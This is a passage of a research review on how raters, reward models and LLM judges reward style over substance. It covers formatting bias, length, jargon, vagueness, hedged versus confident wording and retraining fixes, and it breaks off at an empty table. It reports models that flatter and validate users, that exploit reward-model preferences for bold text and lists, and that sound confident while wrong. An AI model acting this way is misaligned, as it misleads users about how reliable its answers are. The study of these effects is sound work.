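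In this case a reward model may have predicted its raters' preferences accurately. The users who tried the update apparently liked it, but a thumbs-up records only what someone thinks of an answer at the time, not whether encouragement to act on impulse later turned out badly. OpenAI, which ran the training, called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements of how much each change contributed, so its account of the thumbs-up signal's role is plausible but unconfirmed. Flattery is also only partly a matter of form. When the model validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, its advice changed as well as its tone.

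### What went with winning on Compar:IA

The Compar:IA study looks at form in more detail than LMArena's adjustments do. The French Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate have run Compar:IA since October 2024. It works much like LMArena, and users can continue the conversation over several turns before they vote. Zilinskas, who works at Compar:IA, and two university colleagues analysed 137,293 votes on French conversations, leaving out ties. They measured only the text users could have seen before voting.

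The first regression covered five layout features and used 137,113 votes on 116 models. A second, joint regression added length and several measures of language, using the 127,092 votes for which all measurements were available. One of these measures is vocabulary variety, the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, so repetitive answers score low. The table shows how the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

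| Feature | Alone | With the other layout features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

These differences are modest. Between two equally strong models, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. Every regression in the table includes a term for each model. Without those terms, the joint estimates would be 29.1% for bold text and 32.3% for vocabulary variety. Much of the raw association therefore arises because models that win often also tend to use more bold text and more varied words.

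The estimates for lists and length are hard to interpret separately because longer answers also tend to have more lists, headings and bold text, and the regression has to divide the association these features share. Lists may still help an answer win, but the data can't isolate their effect from that of the length and bold text that usually come with them.

The 8.3% estimate probably understates how much length matters. The joint regression also includes the share of distinct words in the whole answer, which falls automatically as an answer gets longer because common words recur. That measure's estimate was −26.3%, so longer answers also benefit through it. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length to the layout features, it had the largest estimate of all, but that estimate shrank when they added the measures of language. This makes the French result easier to reconcile with LMArena's,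 where length had the largest weight and the regression had no measure of vocabulary. The two sites also scale their differences by different methods, so the sizes of their estimates aren't comparable.

Voters also seemed to reward extra length much less when answers were already long. One standard deviation of additional length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. The median answer had 691 tokens, many times the length of those in PRISM. The weaker effect among longer answers fits the idea that voters want missing information more than bulk.

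Vocabulary variety was almost unrelated to length, and its estimate stayed between 11.7% and 16.8% when the researchers changed the measure or excluded function words or capitalized words. They don't know what voters were responding to. Varied vocabulary may make an answer more pleasant to read, but an answer that covers more specific points also uses more distinct words.

Answers with bold text had higher odds of winning in all 14 subjects the researchers examined, from 15.0% higher in education to 63.7% higher in politics and government. Bold text had no clear advantage in translation, where emphasis has little use.

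The advantage of bold text was also much smaller in longer conversations. In the joint regression, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds when users voted after one turn, but only 3.1% after several. The figure for vocabulary variety changed little, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps bold text helps users navigate an answer, or impresses them, when they have little else to judge by. After several turns, they have also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or habits from those who vote at once, so the comparison can't establish that longer conversations reduce the influence of bold text.

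### Does a preference for style make the votes biased?

Small differences in the odds can still rearrange a ranking, because many models have similar scores. The joint adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. It lowered gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, by 48 places and raised the more concise GPT-5.3 by 43. On Compar:IA's live ranking of 27 July 2026, which used a different set of votes, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

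These changes do not establish that the original ranking was biased or that the adjusted one is more accurate. GPT-5.3 looks more plausible in first place than in 47th, but that judgment relies on an existing belief about which model is better. Other changes look less plausible. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th, although it scores much higher on Epoch AI's capability index than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ended up 12th.

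Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven tests that do not depend on people's preferences. If style only distorted the votes, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to those the tests produce. Four of the comparisons are shown below as rank correlations, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Test | Models | Original ranking | Adjusted for layout | Adjusted for everything |
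|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (a combination of many tests) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for layout lowered the correlation slightly on all seven tests. Adjusting for everything lowered it on six and raised it only on Aider Polyglot, which had ten matching models. The differences are too uncertain to say that either adjustment made the ranking less accurate, but they don't support the claim that it made the ranking more accurate. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, two of the models that moved furthest on the live site, because they have no matching entry in the capabilities index.

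One explanation for the result is that more capable models also use more formatting. Models that used more bold text, lists and headings had higher original ratings on Compar:IA, with a correlation of 0.60. If those models also give better answers, a regression that attributes their advantage to layout will lower their ratings too much. Adjusting for length can cause the same problem, since longer answers are often more complete.

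The external tests are also limited, because they mostly check whether a model can reach a correct result. A clearly organized answer may help a reader understand a tax rule better than a denser one with the same facts. A ranking could therefore measure helpfulness well without closely matching a mathematics test, so the tests can't show whether voters are wrong to favor style.

The ranking also doesn't reflect a single set of tastes. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The users' rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 under the Elo method, but only 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry method. They conclude that the overall ranking represents most individuals poorly, but the gap between the two methods is a reason for caution. Users asked an average of 59 different questions,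 and the ratings covered 20 models, so each model had perhaps six votes per person. Estimates from so few votes would differ widely even if everyone had the same taste.

It is still unclear whether the average voter chooses answers with bold text because those answers are better or because of the bold text itself. If the answers are better, a developer who adds bold text to a weak answer will gain nothing. If the bold text itself wins votes, the developer can climb the ranking without improving the content. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that a voting site test this by showing the same answer with and without its layout to randomly chosen visitors and comparing the votes. Until someone has run this experiment, they recommend that sites publish the original and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can see how much a model's place depends on the adjustment.

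## Reward models tested with altered answers

Reward models are easier to test than voters because researchers can have them score any pair of answers. In a counterfactual test, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep its content as fixed as they can, and check whether the score changes. If they also show both versions to people, they can tell whether the reward model favors the feature as much as people do or more.

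### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can alter some features of an answer by deleting them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected model answers that contained bold text, lists, emojis or links, and removed only that feature from each. Removing bold marks leaves every word in place, but removing a link can take away a source that the reader wanted. Researchers cannot remove jargon or vagueness without replacing words.

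For features like these, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite the answers, for instance to make them longer without changing anything else. But GPT-4o might also smooth the grammar or shift the tone, so comparing the rewrite with the original would not isolate the effect of length. The researchers therefore used a method called RATE, in which GPT-4o rewrites an answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Since GPT-4o had worked on both, its incidental changes should largely cancel out.

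Adding a feature to an answer can also change its content, and these changes do not cancel out. In the paper's example for length, a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one with a figure of 30 minutes a day, a reference to cortisol and the hedge that people "may" benefit. A rater who rejects the long version might dislike its vocabulary or hedging rather than its length. For vagueness, the change in content is deliberate, because the prompt asked for more topics with less detail on each. The paper's main example of a vague answer also arranges its points under labels such as "Data Utilization", while the specific answer is in prose. A reward model that favours structure could therefore choose the vague answer for its layout.

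### What people and reward models chose

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. They also tested three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 100 pairs of answers for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness concerned research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were crowd workers except in the vagueness test, where the researchers judged the pairs themselves.

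The table shows how often people and reward models chose the answer with more of the feature, and how often they disagreed about a pair. Some human results appear only in a chart, so the table describes them in words.

| Feature | People | Reward models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | About the same as the models | 89.5% | 13–15% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | – |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% |
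| Vagueness | Well below the models | About 61% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly below people | About 41% |

The reward models had learned people's strong preference for structure, but they also gave higher scores to longer or vaguer answers, which people tended to reject. People's rejection of longer answers need not contradict the earlier evidence that they like length, because the instruction here was to add words and nothing else.

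With jargon, the reward models failed in a different way, by not learning that people dislike it. They chose the answer with more jargon slightly less than half the time, so on average they didn't favour it. But they disagreed with people on more pairs than the 49% or so expected if their choices had been unrelated to people's. The questions came from the general public, though, and specialists might have welcomed some of the technical terms.

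The LLM judges disagreed with people most about length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split and the reward models stayed close to that split.

A reward model is counted as choosing whichever answer it scores higher, even if the gap is tiny, so a high percentage can come from a mild preference that the model has learned accurately. Suppose that people pick the structured version of every answer 60% of the time. A reward model that has learned this exactly will score the structured version higher every time, and its rate will be 100%. The same effect could explain part of the LLM judges' result on sycophancy, if each judge also picks whichever answer it slightly favours. It can't explain the results for length and vagueness, where people and reward models had opposite preferences.

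The human figures are also imprecise. After the researchers dropped ties and three-way splits, 85 to 98 pairs remained for each feature. With 89 pairs, the 95% interval for length runs from about 24% to 44%, still well below the models' 60.1%. Human judgments on individual pairs are less reliable than the overall figures. The agreement rates imply that all three raters made the same choice in only about one in six of the length pairs, so some of the disagreement between models and people reflects differences among the raters.

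The test of structure is also in doubt because the paper's appendix gives the same prompt for removing structure as for removing agreeable language. This is probably a printing error, since both people and models clearly distinguished between the versions, but if GPT-4o received that prompt, the test did not isolate structure.

### What the training pairs contained

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers describe these labels as human preferences, but Skywork includes some data with answers that were made bad on purpose, so not every label records a person's preference.

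The reward models learned to favour structure because the training pairs favoured it. New raters favoured it too, and more strongly than one would expect from the training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is more noticeable when little else differs between the answers. In ordinary pairs, the quality of the argument can outweigh the layout.

Jargon is an example of how a misleading association could enter the data. People chose answers with technical terms slightly more often than they rejected them, perhaps because better-informed answers use more such terms. When the test varied the jargon but kept the information the same, people chose the plainer version about four times out of five.

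The same explanation works poorly for length and vagueness. In the training pairs, these features had about the same correlation with the labels as with the new raters' choices, and the new raters mostly rejected the longer answers. The reward models' bias toward long or vague answers therefore doesn't seem to come simply from such answers winning more often in training. The models may have learned it from a subset of easy pairs, as Singhal and colleagues proposed for length, or from features that usually accompany length and vagueness, such as layout.

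### Retraining on altered pairs

The researchers then tried to remove each preference with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to only the rejected answer. Further training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature taught the reward model to associate the feature with rejected answers. For structure and jargon, they added 250 ordinary examples to limit side effects.

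The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Feature | How often models chose it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
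| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Retraining worked for jargon and vagueness, while average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. A single model retrained on length, jargon and vagueness together chose the answer with more jargon just over 23% of the time, close to the human rate of 20.9%.

The models chose longer answers less often overall than before, but they agreed with people about individual pairs hardly more often. They seem to have learned a general penalty for length, but not when readers would welcome a longer answer.

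For structure and sycophancy, the estimates suggest more disagreement with people, although the intervals include no change. More disagreement would be expected, because the new pairs penalize a feature whether or not people like it. The reward models already matched people on structure, so a penalty could only move them away. A developer may still have reasons to train against a preference that people share, such as a liking for flattery, but agreement with raters can't measure success in that case.

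### Bold text, lists, emojis and links

Zhang and colleagues ran their deletion test on a wider range of models. For each feature, they prepared 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that feature, and they counted ties as half a win. A model whose choices didn't depend on the feature would score about 50%. The table shows how often five of the models chose the version with the feature. The paper gives two inconsistent figures for GPT-4 Turbo on lists.

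| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM judge | 89.5% | 71–76% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B, which compares two answers directly | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias, which is FsfairX retrained against other biases | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

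Nearly all the models tested favoured bold text, but their other preferences mostly differed. For example, FsfairX strongly disfavoured emojis, while GPT-4 favoured them. The preferences therefore depend on each model's training data and design. Retraining FsfairX to reduce biases other than layout made it favour bold text less and lists more.

People did not judge these altered pairs. For human preferences, Zhang and colleagues used about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where winning answers more often had bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". Answers that GPT-4 preferred in other datasets showed the same pattern, usually more strongly. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but the researchers found no such preference among voters. This suggests that GPT-4 favours both more than people do, but the evidence is weaker than for jargon because people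 and GPT-4 judged different answers. Compar:IA's voters did show a slight preference for emojis.

Formatting could also override GPT-4's other judgments. Two models gave the same correct result when asked how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts, and GPT-4 preferred the answer with the more rigorous working. When the researchers added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one. This is only one example, but Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Style Outweighs Substance*. LLM judges put style ahead of factuality and safety, and their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following.

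### How little biased data it takes

To find out how much data it takes to create such a preference, Zhang and colleagues started from 71,600 pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled. They removed every example that contained the feature under study, trained a reward model on the rest, and repeated the training with a small number of added pairs. In each added pair, the chosen answer had the feature and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

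| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 pairs were enough to move the model from indifference to choosing the list in 71.5% of cases. Their effect was unusually strong because the model could fit them only by rewarding the list format, and the researchers had removed examples that might have taught it otherwise. In an ordinary dataset, some answers with lists lose, which would counteract the effect. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a layout preference from very little data, but not that any dataset with 1% biased pairs will produce one.

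Removing all examples with a feature is a poor defence. It left a slight preference for bold text in this experiment, and removing both bold text and lists from the full dataset discarded 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. A two-headed reward model worked better. It was similar to ODIN but used counts of bold words and list items instead of length, and it reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little loss of accuracy.

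### From the score to the answers

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether language models would exploit these preferences. They used a reward model trained with 0.70% added bold pairs and 1.40% added list pairs, which together made up about 2% of the dataset. With best-of-N selection, increasing the number of candidates raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

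Training changed the answers much more. The researchers started from an SFT model that almost never used bold text and compared three training methods using the same reward model. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers, and the reward model labelled them once. In iterative DPO, the researchers split the prompts into three rounds, and after each round the newly trained model wrote the answers for the next. In PPO, the model also trained on fresh answers throughout.

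| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| After offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| After iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| After PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had produced about as much bold text and as many lists as offline DPO did with 60,000. The rest of the increase came in the later rounds. The formula for ideal training suggests that this happened because the researchers replaced the reference model after each round, so the KL penalty no longer held the model near its starting point. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), before rescaling, so three rounds multiply it by exp(3r/β). Three rounds therefore have the same target as a single round with one-third of the penalty.

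The added pairs were not necessary for this result. Zhang and colleagues compared their models with one that other researchers had trained from the same SFT model by iterative DPO, using a reward model fitted to a larger collection of preference data. That model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any model trained with the deliberately biased reward.

### Which biases a simple correction can remove

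Retraining is not the only way to correct a reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, changed its internal calculation instead. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the answer as a list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for answers with a feature, did the same for answers without it, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p, called a linear probe. They then removed whatever part of h lay along that direction:

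h′ = h − (p·h)p

If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w, the correction lowers it by (p·h)(w·p). An answer far along the length direction loses a lot of any reward it got for length, and the correction leaves other directions unchanged.

The researchers tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can be made longer and stay correct. DeBERTa, an older model, chose the correct answer over an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise, which is no better than guessing, and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. After the correction, both figures were about 46%, so the higher figure for verbose answers had come almost entirely from their length.

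The four newer models had the opposite bias, favoring short answers. One from the Allen Institute for AI chose the correct answer 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% of the time when it was verbose. The correction raised the figure for verbose answers to 75.5% and barely changed the figure for concise ones. The developers of these models had selected training data to prevent a preference for length, and seem to have gone too far. Length bias therefore varies between reward models, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' figure of 60.1% applies to the models they tested.

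The same method reduced the penalty for hedged answers. It also reduced position bias, though not in every model. Position bias is the tendency to score a multiple-choice answer partly by its place among the options.

Sycophancy was hard to correct. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. On one set of reasoning tasks, the correction reduced such errors in a Skywork model from 36.5% to 16.0%. But where the model had been wrong and the user was right, its rate of agreement with the user also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Agreement with the user is sometimes a useful sign that an answer is correct, and the correction reduced useful agreement as well as harmful agreement.

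Fein and colleagues also found that rewards varied with which language model's writing an answer resembled. They measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with several others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They argue that no single direction can remove this preference, because a language model's style is tied to the content of its answers and varies with the prompt.

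### More data and larger models

Reward models may favor style too much partly because they are too small or trained on too little data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using votes to determine which answer was preferred. They measured how closely length and layout marks were related to the votes and to the models' predictions.

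Both features were more strongly related to the predictions than to the votes, so the models exaggerated a preference people had. The exaggeration tended to shrink as the models and the training data grew. Early in training, a model correctly predicted 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter answer had won. With further training, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second slowly improved. The models apparently learned quickly that longer answers usually win, but needed far more examples to learn when shorter ones win.

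Reward models that relied less on style did not do better on every evaluation. Wang and colleagues found that their models' fit to Chatbot Arena votes and to GPT-4's judgments stopped improving or got worse as training continued, partly because these judgments themselves favoured style. Adjusting for length and layout changed results a lot on both sets, but very little on a set labelled by trained annotators under strict quality control. A reward model that relies less on style can therefore look worse when the people or models judging it rely on style more.

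## Confident and hedged wording

How sure an answer sounds is harder to measure than its word count or number of headings. A hedge is wording that signals uncertainty, such as "I think" or "it may be", and a strengthener is wording that signals confidence, such as "certainly". A plain statement has neither. Readers use these signals to decide what to check, so training that favours the wrong wording can mislead them about how reliable an answer is.

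### Instructions can push either way

When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. It listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density before suggesting that the cannonball might knock the pumpkin over, crack it or obliterate it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode.

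The InstructGPT paper partly attributes the model's hedging to an instruction that raters reward epistemic humility. This is an informed guess, because the paper uses a hand-picked example and reports no comparison with raters who hadn't received the instruction. The caution also helped when a prompt told InstructGPT to answer "I have no comment" if it was unsure. It tended to give truthful but uninformative answers rather than confident falsehoods, and GPT-3 was worse at this.

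In its technical report on the Kimi K2 model (2025), Moonshot AI, by contrast, describes rules that discouraged hedging. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model judged its own answers against written rubrics, and these judgements supplied the reward. The rubrics favoured clear, direct answers. They barred certain ways of gaming the judge, such as opening with praise for the user's question, as well as self-qualification, including disclaimers and remarks that the answer might be wrong. The developers warned that the rubrics could favour assertive answers even to ambiguous or subjective questions, and that the model might overstate its certainty as a result.

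In both cases, the developer chose whether to encourage or discourage hedging, and neither rule depends on whether the model knows the answer. A general reward for humility encourages the model to hedge even about things it knows, such as pumpkins, while a general ban on self-qualification discourages hedging even where the model is likely to be wrong.

### Raters miss errors in assertive answers

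Even without such rules, raters might favour assertive wording because it makes errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this with news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. They first had crowd workers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error, while a separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the ratings most, much more than factual errors did.

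To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. The crowd workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the mismatch did not affect whether the claims were true. The researchers suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer's quality and let it influence their other judgments.

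In the main experiment, five models wrote 1,500 answers under hidden instructions. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain answer, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another for an authoritative, persuasive one, as if it knew the topic well. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark errors. Because the hidden instructions might change how many errors the answers really contained, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

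| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found nearly twice as many errors in those answers as in the cautious ones. The workers also missed more misrepresentations of the source text when the answer was assertive. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors they reported.

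The percentages imply only about 50 to 60 answers per row, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be partly chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that. The researchers rated the answers themselves, knowing what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

A more serious complication is that the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate, from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from their main results and report that including them does not significantly change the conclusions. But if the models refused the hardest questions, the remaining cautious answers were to easier ones. These answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Both effects could explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why crowd workers found more.

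The cautious answers' lower quality might explain that. Asked to give a cautious answer to a request for a sloe gin recipe, one model said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. The mismatched answers suggest that raters who already think an answer is poor may be readier to mark its facts as wrong. The experiment supports the claim that raters are more suspicious of cautious answers, but it doesn't show that tone causes all of that suspicion.

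Raters can therefore reward assertiveness without liking it. If they want accurate answers but miss more errors in assertive ones, they will rate assertive answers higher, and a reward model trained on their ratings will learn to do the same.

Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs of the effect in trained models. At a given quality rating, answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than those from Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the companies started from different base models and used different data. Even after RLHF, Llama 2's answers were not always assertive. With no hidden instruction, its answer about making sloe gin at home included a warning that this could be illegal and advice against trying it without proper knowledge.

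### Disliking hedges is different from liking confidence

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its quality rating. This could arise because raters like confidence or because they only dislike hedges. If they like confidence, they should prefer "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" to "It's Nouakchott", and prefer both to "Maybe it's Nouakchott". If they only dislike hedges, they should rate the first two equally and the third lower. Testing the two explanations separately requires comparing plain statements with both confident and hedged ones.

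In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared a reward model with human readers. They gave the model, which came from the open-source project OpenAssistant, questions about the capitals of countries, paired with replies in 30 common phrasings. They also showed 25 people similar questions with only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

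| Wording | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model scored replies with strengtheners far below plain ones, and replies with hedges lower still. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these average scores imply that a plain reply beats a strengthened one 96% of the time, and a strengthened reply beats a hedged one 94% of the time. The scores show a bias towards plain wording, with a further penalty for hedges, rather than the bias towards certainty that the paper describes.

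The paper describes the scored replies as marker phrases but doesn't make clear whether they included the name of a capital. If they didn't, the reward model was scoring sentence fragments unlike anything in its training data, so the order of the averages is more informative than their exact values.

The researchers then examined four preference datasets used to train the reward model. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of chosen answers and 2.95% of rejected ones, and hedges in 4.47% and 5.02%. In direct comparisons, plain answers won 9% more often than strengthened ones. Hedged answers won 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones.

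Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of certainty. Their data support this, although the penalty on hedges is small. Some of that penalty may be for failing to answer, because their list of hedges includes "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which often leave the user without an answer. The comparison also doesn't adjust for correctness or length. One of the four datasets is called synthetic, so some of its labels may not come from people.

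The quality ratings in Hosking and colleagues' experiment show a similar asymmetry. Cautious answers got the lowest ratings, while assertive ones scored only slightly higher than answers written without a hidden instruction. The instruction to be assertive also asked for a persuasive answer from someone knowledgeable, so even the slight gain may not come from tone.

Not all raters dislike hedges. Visitors to LMArena disfavoured cautious, noncommittal framing, but caution phrases had almost no weight in the PRISM ratings, and PRISM's raters disfavoured definite opinions. Overall, there is moderate evidence that raters penalise hedges and weak evidence that they generally like strengtheners.

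### Why strengtheners can spread anyway

Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models and the Llama 2 family at different stages of training. The RLHF models used more strengtheners than hedges, although a reward for plain wording might be expected to make strengtheners rarer. The base models and an SFT model used more hedges than strengtheners.

A penalty on hedges is enough to produce this reversal. Suppose a model gives 40 plain, 40 hedged and 20 strengthened answers in every 100, and training divides the odds of a hedged answer by five while keeping the ratio of plain to strengthened answers the same. The proportions become 40 to 8 to 20, or 59% plain, 12% hedged and 29% strengthened. The share of strengthened answers rises from 20% to 29% even though training didn't reward them.

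The shift is larger if the prompt asks the model to signal how certain it is, because a plain answer doesn't meet that request. Among the answers with a marker, strengtheners rise from one-third to 71%. Most of the researchers' prompts made such a request. With such a prompt, even a reward model that scores plain statements above strengtheners would push the language model towards strengtheners, as long as it scores hedges lower still.

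When prompts did not ask for reasoning or a certainty level, at most 5% of the models' answers to multiple-choice questions contained wording that marked confidence or doubt. Across all the prompts that did ask, nine chat models from 2023 used strengtheners (confident wording) in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The wording was therefore some guide to accuracy, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

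The results on reliance suggest that a model can sound overconfident without using any strengtheners. People relied on a plain statement almost as often as on "I'm certain". Removing a hedge therefore changes how people treat an answer, even if the model adds nothing in its place. The participants were all in the United States and faced obscure questions about capitals, so they had little besides the wording to judge an answer by.

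In a further experiment, participants answered 50 such questions with feedback after each one. Confident wording on wrong answers harmed their later decisions more than hedges on correct answers did. When every correct answer came with a strengthener and every wrong one with a hedge, participants made the right decision in 97% of rounds. A second group saw five wrong answers with confident wording among the first 20 questions. It decided correctly in 76% of the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% of the later ones, although the wording was accurate by then. A third group saw five correct answers with hedges instead. It decided correctly in 66% of the miscalibrated rounds but 98% of the later ones.

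### Wording and token probabilities

Researchers also use "confidence" for the probability a model gives to its own tokens, which readers normally don't see. This probability can differ completely from how confident the wording sounds. A model may assign 99% to every token of "I'm not sure, maybe it's Luganville", meaning that it is very likely to write that sentence. It may also write "It's definitely Luganville" after giving another city nearly the same probability. A third measure is the confidence score a model states when asked.

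*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared how assertive GPT-4's explanations sounded with the model's uncertainty scores. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, explained each verdict and gave an uncertainty score, which the researchers adjusted using a separate set of examples. A version of GPT-4o that they had trained on human ratings then scored the assertiveness of each explanation. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was only 0.3, so a reader could learn little about the model's certainty from its tone.

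The researchers also had 467 people rate a selection of explanations. Their ratings correlated fairly well with the automatic assertiveness scores (0.59) but poorly with the model's certainty (0.15). The second figure probably overstates the mismatch, because the selection included explanations that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound more or less assertive. These rewrites kept the original verdict's certainty score despite the change in tone, which lowers the correlation. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not compare models before and after preference training, so their results show a mismatch but not where it arose.

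Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed token probabilities through training. They asked 22,267 factual questions and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities:

p̄ = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T)^(1/T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a high-confidence error if p̄ was at least 0.95. The table covers Tülu 3 8B from its Llama 3.1 base to its final version. The last training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether answers are correct. The final column can be calculated from the other two.

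| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong, as a share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
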